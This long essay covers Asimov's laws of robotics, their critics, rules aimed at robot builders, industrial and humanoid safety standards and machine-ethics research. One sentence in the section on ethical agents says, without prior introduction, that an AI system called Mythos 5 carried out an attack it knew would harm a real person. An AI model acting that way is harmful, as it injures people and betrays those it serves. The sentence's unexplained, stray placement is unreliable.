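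A strict ranking of the laws would not have produced this loop. As Asimov worded them, obedience always comes before self-protection, so Speedy should have gone straight to the pool, however casual the order or great the danger. The loop appears because the laws' potentials are weighed against each other instead of strictly ranked. Asimov had a sensible reason for this, since under a strict ranking anyone's careless remark could destroy a robot worth as much as a battleship.

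A ranking can still cause a loop if the higher rule applies only some of the time. In a notebook for a robotics course, also called *Runaround*, students program a simulated robot to steer toward selenium, then add a higher-priority rule that makes it turn away when it gets too close. In the notebook's own run of the program, the robot began to "thrash" between left and right. Self-protection outranks the order to approach, but the rule stops applying once the robot has retreated, so the robot approaches again.

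Engineers can deal with this sort of deadlock. Clarke suggests that a robot should detect when it is stuck, then choose at random or move a short distance and reconsider. In Asimov's later novels, advanced robots choose at random when two options seem equally bad. The circling robot is one of the less serious problems with the laws.

### When the First Law forbids every choice

A strict ranking causes more trouble at the top. Neither half of the First Law mentions probability, although almost anything a robot does, or fails to do, carries some risk to somebody. Suppose a robot reads the law strictly, so that any chance of harm rules out a choice. It then finds a warehouse worker trapped under a fallen shelf:

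| Robot's choice | Chance that the worker suffers further injury |
|---|---|
| Lift the shelf | 2% |
| Go for help first | 10% |
| Do nothing | 60% |

The law forbids all three choices, but the robot can't avoid making one of them. A person would lift the shelf.

The obvious repair is to tell the robot to pick whichever choice carries the least risk of harm, and to consult the lower laws only when two choices are equally safe. The robot would then lift the shelf, but the Second Law would have almost no effect on what it does, because two choices are almost never exactly equally safe. Suppose a nurse orders the robot to carry clean sheets down a corridor, with a one in ten million chance of knocking somebody over. If the robot causes no risk by staying where it is, it will never move, because the smallest difference in risk outranks the most important order. If it also counts accidents it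 could prevent elsewhere, it will ignore the sheets and look for someone in danger.

A more practical designer would set a threshold and let the robot ignore risks below, say, one in a million per task. The robot can then deliver the sheets. But at 10,000 tasks a day, each with a risk just under the threshold, robots will hurt someone about once every hundred days, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. The threshold also doesn't help in the case of the worker under the shelf, where all three choices exceed it and the robot still has to compare them.

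Comparing probabilities is not enough either, because injuries differ in severity and the First Law doesn't specify how to weigh them. Clarke asks how a robot should choose between a high probability of slight harm to one person and a low probability of serious harm to another. Suppose one choice carries a 50% chance of a bruise and the other a 1% chance of a death. If a bruise counts as 1 and a death as 1,000, the expected harm is 0.5 for the first choice and 10 for the second, so the robot should risk the bruise. If a death counts as only 10, the expected harm of the second choice falls to 0.1, so the robot should risk the death.

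Asimov's robots weighed risks in this way from the beginning. In his first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches up a little girl to save her from a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Under a strict First Law, he could not have touched her. In the later novels, robots generally treat harm they cause as worse than harm they allow. In one story, robots choose between people by counting them, because judging each person's worth would take so long that the robots could not act.

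Someone who wants to keep a strict law could drop the duty to rescue. A robot that only has to avoid causing injury can usually comply by standing still. This works well for a welding arm behind a fence, but it is less reliable for a driverless car on a motorway or a humanoid on a staircase, where stopping suddenly may hurt someone. Dropping the duty would also allow a robot to do nothing while a child drowned.

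Better sensors and faster computers would make the robot's estimates more accurate, but they would not reduce every risk to zero or determine how many bruises are as bad as one death. Engineers reasonably weigh risks whenever they decide how fast a machine may move near people. But a robot that weighs risks needs far more guidance than the First Law provides, and people who disagree about the weights could build very different robots and all claim that theirs follow the law.

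### "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm"

The First Law's endless duty to prevent harm causes trouble even in Asimov's own stories. In "Little Lost Robot", people have to work for short periods in gamma radiation that does them little harm, and robots keep rushing in to "rescue" them. Officials therefore obtain robots without this duty, which is the second half of the First Law.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", robots like these take over a whole society. Astounding Science Fiction published the story in 1947, four months after Asimov's. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival opens a shop full of sleek black robots called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids offer every home a free trial. Underhill is so upset that he drives through a red light, and a humanoid helping the police comes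 to speak to him. Instead of punishing him, it explains that driving is "really much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

The humanoids also take over people's businesses, saying that nobody needs to look after himself any more. They say they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". People who resist them undergo brain surgery that leaves them content. The humanoids' inventor tries to stop them, and after his operation he announces that he is happy. At the end, Underhill sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

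Nobody in Williamson's story builds a hostile robot. Stoddard points out in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle instead of going back to the old monsters. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* finds the same basic rules in the Prime Directive and the Three Laws, except that Williamson's version leaves out self-preservation.

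Given their directive, the humanoids' reasoning about cars is hard to fault. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year, and a machine that drives better than people could prevent many of those deaths. If Underhill orders a humanoid to let him drive again, the First Law outranks his order. He loses a little freedom each time a humanoid takes over another task, but protecting freedom isn't part of the directive, so the humanoids have no reason to consider that loss.

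A defender of Asimov could answer that losing one's freedom is also a harm, and that a robot that understood harm well would leave Underhill alone. Perhaps it would, but it would first have to weigh his freedom against the danger to him and to other drivers, and its conclusion would override his. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, listed among their basic questions when a machine should stop a person from harming herself. The question becomes more pressing as robots improve, because only a very capable robot can protect people against their will.

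In *Robot Ethics*, an editorial for the journal *Science*, the science fiction writer Robert Sawyer (2007) draws on Williamson's story to suggest that all attempts to govern complex robots with coded rules may be misguided. The story doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the trouble in it comes from an unlimited duty to guard everyone from everything. A rule that a robot must slow down when someone comes near is limited, and would give the robot no reason to conquer a planet.

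### Whether the laws would be fair to robots

Sloman thought the prior question was whether engineers should install the laws even if they could. In his reply to McCauley, he called the laws "pretty silly" and a form of racialism or speciesism. He imagined a robot that was as intelligent as a person, had lived as long, and had as many friends and dependants. He saw no reason to hold such a robot to different ethical laws from anyone else, and thought imposing them would sometimes be unethical.

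His objection applies more to some of the laws than to others. Most people already accept a duty not to injure others. In Asimov's story "Evidence", nobody can tell from a politician's behaviour whether he is a robot, because a robot under the laws acts much like a very good man. But no one would accept the Second Law's duty of obedience toward every stranger in the street. As Clarke reads that law, a human could order a robot to take itself apart, and the robot would have to comply unless doing so would hurt somebody.

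This objection becomes stronger as robots become more like people. It would apply to a robot with a mind like a person's, but not to a vacuum cleaner, which has no friends and no life to lose. Engineers might avoid the objection by building an intelligent robot that was glad to obey, but Sloman's question would then be whether it was fair to build it that way.

### Whether any set of rules could work

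Clarke found that even Asimov's robots could not behave as they do in the stories without further laws. He added one that forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions, and another that forbids it to help build a robot that isn't governed by them. He also wanted robots to obey the robots placed over them and to do the jobs they were programmed to do. The longer list is more complete, but it has more vague terms and more possible conflicts. Clarke expected that any official attempt to write such laws would end in "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use.

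He concluded that Asimov's stories disprove the idea Asimov began with, and that nobody can reliably constrain robots with a set of rules. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) also concluded from the stories that no robot can guarantee the right action in time in every situation.

Clarke's conclusion is too sweeping. A single story can expose a gap in a rule, and the conflicts in the First Law are real, but stories can't show how often a rule would fail. Asimov looked for failures because he needed them for his plots. McCauley read many of the same stories and came away with the impression that the laws were nearly perfect and failed only in the most improbable situations, but neither his impression nor Clarke's is evidence about real robots.

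The argument also depends on how reliable the laws must be. Asimov compared them to safety valves, which people fit even though some stick. A simple rule can prevent many injuries without covering every situation, particularly if the robot can check it with a sensor instead of judging what harm means. The case against Asimov is much stronger when the rules are supposed to cover everything a robot might do, as his were. A robot would then need good judgement to apply them, and the laws would not make a robot with bad judgement safe.

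Clarke suggested that the people who design, test and maintain robots could still use the laws as guidelines for their own work.

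## The case for rules that bind builders and users instead of robots

Murphy and Woods went further than Clarke, who recommended Asimov's laws to engineers as guidelines. In 2009 they wrote three new laws and addressed the first to people. Murphy works on rescue robots, which search places such as collapsed buildings while a human operator directs them. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a blog post from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, Murphy describes the work as having "humans behind the robot and humans in front of the robot". Asimov's laws concern only the robot between them.

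### Who has to answer for the robot

Murphy and Woods take two terms from the book *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Functional morality assumes that a robot understands enough to make moral decisions itself. Operational morality links a robot's actions to the people who designed, bought, installed and supervised it, and who may have to answer for those actions.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a patient in a hospital corridor. Someone taking the functional view would ask whether the robot weighed the patient's safety properly against the urgency of the delivery. Someone taking the operational view would ask who set the robot's top speed, who chose a model that cannot see round corners, and who let it run during visiting hours. A court would also ask about the people, because legally the robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable for the damage.

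A robot would need more than good judgement to take over that responsibility. People make decisions knowing that others may ask them to explain their choices, and that they could lose a job or a lawsuit if their answer is poor. A robot that runs on a language model can now produce an explanation, but it has no job or money to lose.

Holding people responsible can also put the blame on the wrong person. Murphy and Woods point out that organisations still commonly attribute accidents to human error, even when the system was running by itself. The operator on duty may then take the blame for someone else's decision to save money by leaving out a sensor.

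### The three laws of responsible robotics

Under Murphy and Woods's first law, nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Murphy and Woods thought their own profession often fell short. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive an autonomous car from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the permissions it needed, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. Murphy and Woods write that some research groups would rather ask forgiveness than permission. They want safety plans, checklists and recorders like the black boxes in aircraft, and they suggest that developers imagine what a panel of experts would write about their robot after an accident.

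Their second law replaces obedience with responsiveness: "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." A robot might ignore a hacker, and if someone exceeds their authority, it might ask them to have a superior confirm the order. This deals with Clarke's intruder, who could stop a robot guard under Asimov's laws just by telling it to wait. The law also covers people who give no orders. A robot that passes a patient in a corridor should perhaps acknowledge her as well as avoid her.

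The third law lets a robot protect itself, provided that it can hand control smoothly to someone else and still comply with the first two laws. Murphy and Woods had remotely operated robots in mind, such as those that bomb squads use. The operator sees the scene through a poor interface and after a delay, so a robot that waits for permission to protect itself may act too late. But a robot that acts for itself must also be able to return control smoothly. The driverless taxis that blocked San Francisco's junctions in 2025 failed to do this because they all sent requests for help at once, faster than people could respond.

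"Highest professional standards" is as vague as "harm", but people can cope with a vague duty much better than a robot can. An inspector or a court can spend months hearing experts before deciding whether a company took enough care, while Asimov's robot has to decide what counts as harm before the man falls into the furnace.

The second and third laws pose a harder problem because both begin "A robot must". Murphy and Woods mean that people must build robots this way, but a robot that responds to each person's role has to tell a nurse from a visitor or a thief, which requires some of the judgement they took away from Asimov's robot. They admit the irony that their human-centred laws call for more capable robots.

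### An oath, a charter and a resolution

McCauley's oath for roboticists, which was meant to preserve the spirit of Asimov's laws, remained a proposal. Medical licensing bodies can stop a dangerous doctor from practising, but anyone can build a robot without a licence. A company can also replace an engineer who refuses to work on an unsafe product.

Governments were making plans at about the same time. According to Sawyer's editorial *Robot Ethics*, South Korea's ministry of commerce, industry and energy established a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007 because it expected robots to become part of daily life. A European research network planned guidelines on safety, security, privacy, traceability and identifiability, and Japan's economy ministry issued policies on how household robots should behave. Sawyer took these as governments' own versions of Asimov's laws. But in South Korea, a 2008 law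 on promoting the robot industry defined the charter as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots. The 2007 draft never became binding.

In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament said that Asimov's laws must be regarded as addressed to the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. It also asked for a register of advanced robots, a code of conduct for engineers and compulsory insurance.

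The Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. This suggestion caused most of the argument, and more than 150 experts objected to it in an open letter the following year. They reasonably worried that manufacturers could avoid liability if a robot was legally responsible for itself, which would defeat the purpose of aiming the laws at manufacturers. The resolution had no legal force, and the Commission did not propose electronic persons. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The European Union instead revised its ordinary law on defective products, which will explicitly cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026.

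### The British principles

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group included Bryson and Winfield, who both rejected the idea of a robot revolt. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, set out the five rules the group wrote. In short, they are:

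1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
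5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group shared some of the practical objections to Asimov's laws, but it mainly objected that he wrote them for robots, as if robots were people, when the law has to apply to the humans who design and use robots.

The fourth rule was the hardest to word. It covers the danger that a lonely person may become attached to a robot pet, and the manufacturer could then claim that the pet has needs that cost money. Asimov's laws miss this danger because no one is injured and the robot obeys every order. The group wanted owners to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what the machine really is.

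An early draft also included a version of Asimov's Third Law, which gave manufacturers and owners a right to build self-defence into a robot, for example with a taser against thieves. The group deleted the phrase, and Boden and colleagues note that this goes further than existing law.

For the fifth rule, the group thought robots should be treated like cars rather than pets. Britain kept a register of who was responsible for each car but had no equivalent for dogs or cats. With a register of robots, an injured person would know whom to approach first, even if the designer and the user turned out to share the blame. Britain has no general register of robots, but since 2019 the operators of most drones have had to register and label their aircraft.

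The research councils put the principles online in 2011, and a British standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, incorporated them in 2016. But BS 8611 is guidance, and Boden and colleagues did not intend the principles as hard-and-fast laws. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, accepts that robots are products but argues that their safety also depends on where and how people use them, so a robot that is safe in a warehouse may not be safe in a nursery. Boddington also warns that handing people's tasks to robots may change how others assign responsibility, and that existing law may not be ready for this.

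### Hazard analysis and force limits

Safety engineers have been making robots safer for decades without requiring them to understand ethics. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot itself and another for the finished installation, including the tool on the end of the arm, the part it handles and the space around it. Companies often choose to comply with such a standard because laws or customers require proof that a machine is safe. Asimov's laws are three sentences long, while the current second part of ISO 10218 is 223 pages, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025). The previous edition of that part was 72 pages, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

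*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes the method behind such standards as risk assessment followed by risk reduction. The study comes from a group within IEEE, an international association of engineers. For a robot arm that loads metal sheets into a press, an engineer first lists what could hurt somebody at every stage, including cleaning and repairs. The arm could crush a worker against the press, drop a sheet, or start moving while someone is inside clearing a jam. For each hazard, the engineer estimates how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way.

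The engineer then tries to remove the hazard through design, perhaps by moving the press away from the arm so nobody can be caught between them. If that is impossible, the engineer adds a guard, such as a fence with a gate that stops the arm when the gate opens. A worker who goes in to clear a jam can lock the gate open and carry the key, so no one can restart the arm from outside. Training and warning signs come last because they work only if people pay attention.

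A guard can fail, so the standard also limits how often. Prather and Keller write that the most important safety functions of an industrial robot typically have to reach performance level d. At that level, the chance of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour, or less than once in about 114 years of continuous running. A failure counts as dangerous if the protection would not work when someone needed it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The First Law doesn't specify how small a risk a robot may ignore, whereas the committee behind the standard chose a number that people can check and dispute.

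Some robots work next to people without a fence. One way to make this acceptable is to limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze anyone. A 2016 specification set separate limits for different parts of the body. For steady pressure, it allowed up to 140 newtons on a hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but only 65 newtons on the face. The 2025 edition includes the specification's requirements for robots that work alongside people. According to ANSI, it also sorts robots into two classes and describes how to test the maximum force of robots in Class I, the less powerful class.

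A force limit applies to the whole application. An arm that applies little force can still cut someone if it carries a knife, so the engineer has to assess the arm and the knife together. This is why the second part of the standard is so long.

### How far away a person has to be

The other way to do without a fence is to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. Sensors measure how far away the nearest person is, and the robot brakes if the distance falls below a safe minimum. That minimum is the sum of four distances:

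- how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops
- how far the robot moves before it starts braking
- how far it moves while braking
- an allowance for sensor error and for an outstretched arm

Suppose a robot moving towards a person at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. Engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so in those 0.4 seconds the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot moves 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it brakes. If it slows at a steady rate, its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres per second, and it covers another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres. With an allowance of 0.20 metres, the minimum separation is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

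The same brakes give very different results at other speeds:

| Robot's speed (m/s) | Stopping time (s) | Person walks (m) | Robot moves before braking (m) | Robot moves while braking (m) | Allowance (m) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | about 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.12 |

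A robot can therefore keep working but slow down as somebody approaches, instead of stopping whenever anyone comes within two metres. In most of these cases the person moves farther than the robot, so faster sensors and brakes help even when the robot is slow.

The robot needs to measure a distance and compare it with a number. It doesn't need to distinguish people from objects, since it can safely stop for a trolley as well. People make all the judgements when they choose the numbers. In the first example, the robot would have to start stopping when someone running at 3 metres per second was 1.65 metres away, so a robot set to stop at 1.09 metres could still be moving when they reached it. The employer has to keep people from running there, or the engineer has to choose a larger distance. If neither does, an investigator can find out who made the decision.

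### Whether an automatic brake follows the First Law

Barthelmess and Furbach write that robots are sometimes designed so that Asimov's laws are "implicit consequences of their functionality", citing cars that brake for obstacles. If they are right, good safety engineering already gives people what Asimov wanted.

An automatic braking system estimates how long the car has before it hits something. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres a second, so a pedestrian 28 metres ahead is two seconds away. With good brakes the car can stop in about 12 metres, so the system has time to warn the driver and then brake if the driver does nothing.

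In this case the brake does what the first half of the First Law requires, without any rule about harm. But if the pedestrian steps out five metres ahead, even instant braking only reduces the impact speed to about 39 kilometres an hour. The brake only makes injury less likely and less serious, which falls short of the First Law's outright ban, but no real machine could guarantee more.

The second half of the First Law also requires a robot to act when a person would otherwise come to harm. A car with an excellent brake doesn't meet that requirement. It will drive past a stranger bleeding at the roadside, because its designers gave it no function for noticing him. The brake does arguably prevent harm when it stops a careless driver from hitting someone. Designers can also add limited forms of rescue, such as the automatic emergency call after a serious crash, which the European Union has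 required in new car models since 2018. But each of these functions deals with one situation that somebody anticipated. Many people who know the story of Williamson's humanoids would be glad that, even together, they don't amount to a general duty to prevent harm.

The order of the laws doesn't come from engineering either. Many cars let the driver cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator, which puts obedience above safety, the reverse of Asimov's ranking. Barthelmess and Furbach mention fly-by-wire aircraft controls, in which a computer processes the pilot's commands before they reach the wings. Some of these systems put safety first and refuse a command that would take the aircraft beyond its limits. Designers chose differently because a driver may know that the obstacle is a plastic bag, while a pilot rarely has a good reason to stall.

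Barthelmess and Furbach are right that a car can protect people without a built-in First Law. But engineers put the brake in the car, and in many countries regulators require them to. The example supports leaving laws out of the robot only as long as somebody enforces rules on the builder. Barthelmess and Furbach seem to accept part of this, since they call for "legal and ethical rules for the commitment of robots" when discussing military drones.

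### A robot that falls over when it stops

Most of this engineering assumes that a robot is safe once it stops. Cutting power immediately, which engineers call a category 0 stop, works for a welding arm because brakes lock its joints and it is bolted to the floor, but as Brooks warned, it does not work for a robot on two legs.

A walking humanoid must constantly adjust its joints to stay balanced. If they lock in the middle of a stride, its weight is no longer above its feet and it topples. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres up and it is already leaning two degrees past its balance point, it will hit the floor in a little over a second with about 580 joules of energy, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from six metres. Prather and Keller worry about pets, toddlers and elderly people trapped underneath.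 Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* notes that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the stop button.

A safety device created a new risk for Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid that moves plastic containers in warehouses. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit would fall whenever the two lost contact. The company then put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. In this type of stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has come safely to rest, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

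A controlled stop takes longer, which increases the separation distance needed. If a humanoid needs 0.1 seconds to react and two seconds to settle, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can get 3.36 metres closer in that time, compared with 0.64 metres for the arm. Few kitchens are large enough for the total separation distance, which also includes how far the robot travels and, in case the controlled stop fails, the length of its fall.

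The controlled stop also depends on the system that may have gone wrong. An emergency stop for an arm is simple, so engineers can estimate how often its parts will fail. A humanoid has to sense its posture, plan a movement and carry it out, and it may fall on a wet floor even when every part works. Prather and Keller therefore think humanoids should be tested on how often they keep their balance under given conditions, not measured by failures per hour. They found no published standard test for this. They look to the car industry, where engineers already analyse dangers that arise when nothing has broken.

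### Standards for humanoids

Companies are selling humanoids before these tests exist. At an industry conference, Agility's Melonee Wise complained that humanoid makers were "silent with regards to safety" and that their robots lacked even a basic emergency stop, according to Tech Briefs. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

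The missing standard is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. By June 2026 ISO was consulting on a committee draft, still well short of publication. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication would come around mid-2028. A parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

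Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots for household or medical use, although a fall could do the most harm in homes and hospitals. An existing standard for personal care robots requires designers to minimise the risk of falling over, but Prather and Keller note that it refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive in January 2027, will place more duties on machine builders in general. Manufacturers will have to consider hazards that may arise as a machine's behaviour changes through learning, and have an outside body assess certain safety components that rely on machine learning. But the regulation sets general goals and leaves the details to technical standards, so humanoid makers still lack the tests they need to show that their robots won't fall on anyone.

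In 2024, Shanghai industry bodies published guidelines asking makers of humanoid robots to ensure that their robots protect human dignity and do not threaten human safety. The guidelines are voluntary and are closer to the British principles than to the separation formula. In early 2026, a standards committee under China's national industry ministry published a framework that mostly lists the humanoid standards China intends to write, including standards on safety and ethics.

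### Situations nobody planned for

Hazard analysis starts with a list of what could go wrong. An engineer can write a good list for an arm that loads a press, because the arm does the same thing all day in the same place. A general-purpose humanoid is supposed to do almost anything, in buildings not designed for robots and among untrained people, so its builder cannot foresee every situation. Critics of rules for builders conclude that such a robot must be able to tell right from wrong, or at least dangerous from safe, when its builder isn't there.

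Rachman and colleagues imagine a humanoid in a care home in 2036. A resident asks it to run a "nice and toasty" bath. A valve can keep the water below scalding whatever the resident asks for or the robot does, so the builder doesn't need to give the robot any ethics for this. Another resident asks for water to take her pills. Fetching water is harmless, but she may have already taken the pills and forgotten. A valve can't prevent a second dose, and no engineer could list every such case in advance.

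Murphy and Woods have a partial answer. Engineers may be unable to predict a particular disturbance, but they can be certain that some will occur, so they can't excuse an accident by calling it unpredictable. They can make a robot stop or return home when it loses its radio signal, whatever caused the loss. Similarly, the care home's robot could leave anything involving medicine to a nurse, without working out whether the resident is confused. The builder only has to foresee that the robot may be wrong about medicine.

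Builders and employers can also limit the work a robot does. A company could sell its humanoid for carrying laundry, record what goes wrong, and add new tasks only after testing them. The law already deals with people who go beyond such limits. If a care home has the robot hand out pills against the manufacturer's instructions, the care home should answer for the result.

These restrictions have drawbacks. A robot that calls a nurse about everything it hasn't been tested on will save the nurses little work, and if it calls too often, they may stop checking properly. The more tasks a robot can do alone, the more its safety depends on its reliability and its own assessment of each situation. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will still make 100 mistakes a day.

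Critics are therefore right that builders of general-purpose robots will have to put some judgement into the machine, but this doesn't make rules for builders unnecessary. The resident who took her pills twice cannot sue the robot, and if its judgement was poor, somebody decided that it was good enough to send into her room. Sloman similarly wrote, in his email on the University of Memphis page, that as long as robots are not like people, their designers have the same responsibilities as the designers of nuclear power stations, chemical plants and dams.

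## The case for giving robots ethical rules of their own

If builders have to put some judgement into a general-purpose robot, they have to decide what kind. Researchers in machine ethics think the robot should be able to consider ethics when it chooses what to do. In *Machine Ethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson distinguish this from developing ethics for the people who use machines. They want to give the machine itself ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the ethical dilemmas it meets.

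Supporters of ethical rules for robots argue that a robot working without supervision will face situations its builders did not foresee. Some of its choices will be ethical ones, because they affect people's safety, freedom or dignity. There may be nobody nearby to step in, or no time to ask, so the robot needs some way to weigh these effects itself.

This argument doesn't depend on robots being likely to revolt, and someone can accept it and still want rules for builders, as the Andersons do. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains replies to the field's critics by eight researchers, writing mostly separately. In it, the Andersons say that an ethical machine would not be morally responsible for its actions, and that the people who designed and built it should take the blame for anything it did wrong.

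### Four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four types. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, illustrate them with examples like these:

| Type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its use can help or hurt people | A kettle that can scald someone |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design keeps it from behaving badly, though it represents no ethical principles | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
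| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose | A care robot that weighs a patient's health against her wish to refuse medicine |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentions and free will | An adult human |

Safety engineers build implicit ethical agents, and everyone in this debate wants them to continue. Full ethical agents may be impossible. The dispute is therefore about explicit ones, and very few existed when it began. The roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two groups that had put even limited moral principles into real robots, the Andersons' and their own.

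Language models have since made it harder to decide what counts as an explicit ethical agent. They can list the ethical considerations in almost any situation, which no laboratory robot of 2017 could do. But an explicit ethical agent must also act on those considerations. Mythos 5 carried out its attack even though it could state, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person.

### Where the principles would come from

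*Moral Machines*, by Wallach and Allen, describes two basic ways to build an explicit ethical agent. In a top-down approach, programmers start with a moral theory and write it into the machine. For example, the machine might estimate how much each action would add to everyone's wellbeing and choose the action with the highest total. Asimov's laws are also top-down. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from many examples of right and wrong actions, much as a program learns to recognise cats from labelled photographs.

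Both approaches have weaknesses. A top-down machine needs an ethical theory that people accept and that it can apply in the time available. A bottom-up machine may pick up the prejudices in its examples, and its builders may be unable to explain its choices. Wallach and Allen thought a combination of the two was the most promising.

The Andersons began with duties that can conflict, such as respecting a patient's decisions and preventing harm to the patient. They gave a learning program cases on which ethicists agreed, and it derived a principle that fitted the ethicists' answers. Roughly, the principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully the patient's own and would either cause any harm or lose the patient a large benefit. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before. They later used a similar method for EthEl, a system that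 reminds patients to take their medicine and decides how to respond when they refuse.

Susan Leigh Anderson does not think Asimov's laws could serve as robots' ethical rules. *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (Anderson) starts from his 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man", about Andrew, a robot with artistic talent who wants to be free. Two young men order Andrew to take himself apart for their amusement, and the Second Law requires him to obey. If Andrew has moral standing, this is the unfairness that Sloman objected to.

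Anderson argues that Asimov's laws are unsatisfactory even if a robot has no rights. She borrows from Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals have no rights but that people who are cruel to them become hard toward other people. By the same reasoning, a law that lets people abuse a humanlike robot could make them treat other people worse. This argument goes further than Sloman's objection because it doesn't depend on what the robot is. But it depends on a claim about human psychology, and it counts against the duty of obedience much more than against the ban on injuring people.

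Anderson recommends starting with machines that only advise humans on ethical questions. The human still decides, and nobody has to settle whether the machine has moral standing. But this approach is little use for a robot that has to act before a human can decide.

### A planner with conditions it must not break

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn part of the First Law into something a program could check. They worked with a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions to reach a goal. An ordinary planner accepts any series that reaches the goal, so a construction robot told to fill a pothole might fill it but leave a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road.

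Weld and Etzioni did not try to define harm in general. In their system, people list conditions that matter and the planner has to protect them. The stronger form of protection is called *dont-disturb*. Let *C* be a condition, W₀ the state of the world at the start, and Wⱼ the state after action number *j*. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every action *j*:

if *C* is true in W₀, then *C* is true in Wⱼ.

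If the condition is about files, the test applies to each file separately. The comparison is always with the starting state, so the program must not cause new violations but does not have to repair old ones.

In their main example, a user tells a software agent to reduce the use of a disk to below 90%. The protected condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The planner considers deleting a research paper that has no copy, and finds that this would break the condition. It has four possible responses:

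- **Disavow** the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. Deleting a file that does not exist changes nothing.
- **Confront** it, if the damage happens only in certain circumstances, by preventing those circumstances. A robot carrying coffee could put a lid on the cup, so that a bump does not spill it.
- **Evade** it, by making something else true that keeps the condition satisfied. The agent can copy the paper to tape and then delete it.
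- **Refuse** the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Deleting the paper always destroys it, so the agent has to copy it first or leave it alone. If no safe plan exists, the agent disobeys the user, just as Asimov's First Law outranks the Second.

A weaker form of protection, called *restore*, lets the agent violate a condition temporarily if the condition is true again when the plan ends. The construction robot could block a lane while it works, as long as it moves the steamroller afterwards. Direct orders outrank *restore*, so the agent will leave a mess if it can't obey otherwise. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. It can miss a tidier method because it doesn't go back and reconsider how it reached the goal.

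This design avoids situations in which the First Law forbids every choice. Weld and Etzioni assume that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every *dont-disturb* condition. They also assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state and that its actions have fully predictable results. A real robot can't rely on any of these assumptions. For example, a shelf may already have fallen on someone, and lifting it may carry a small risk of worsening the injury.

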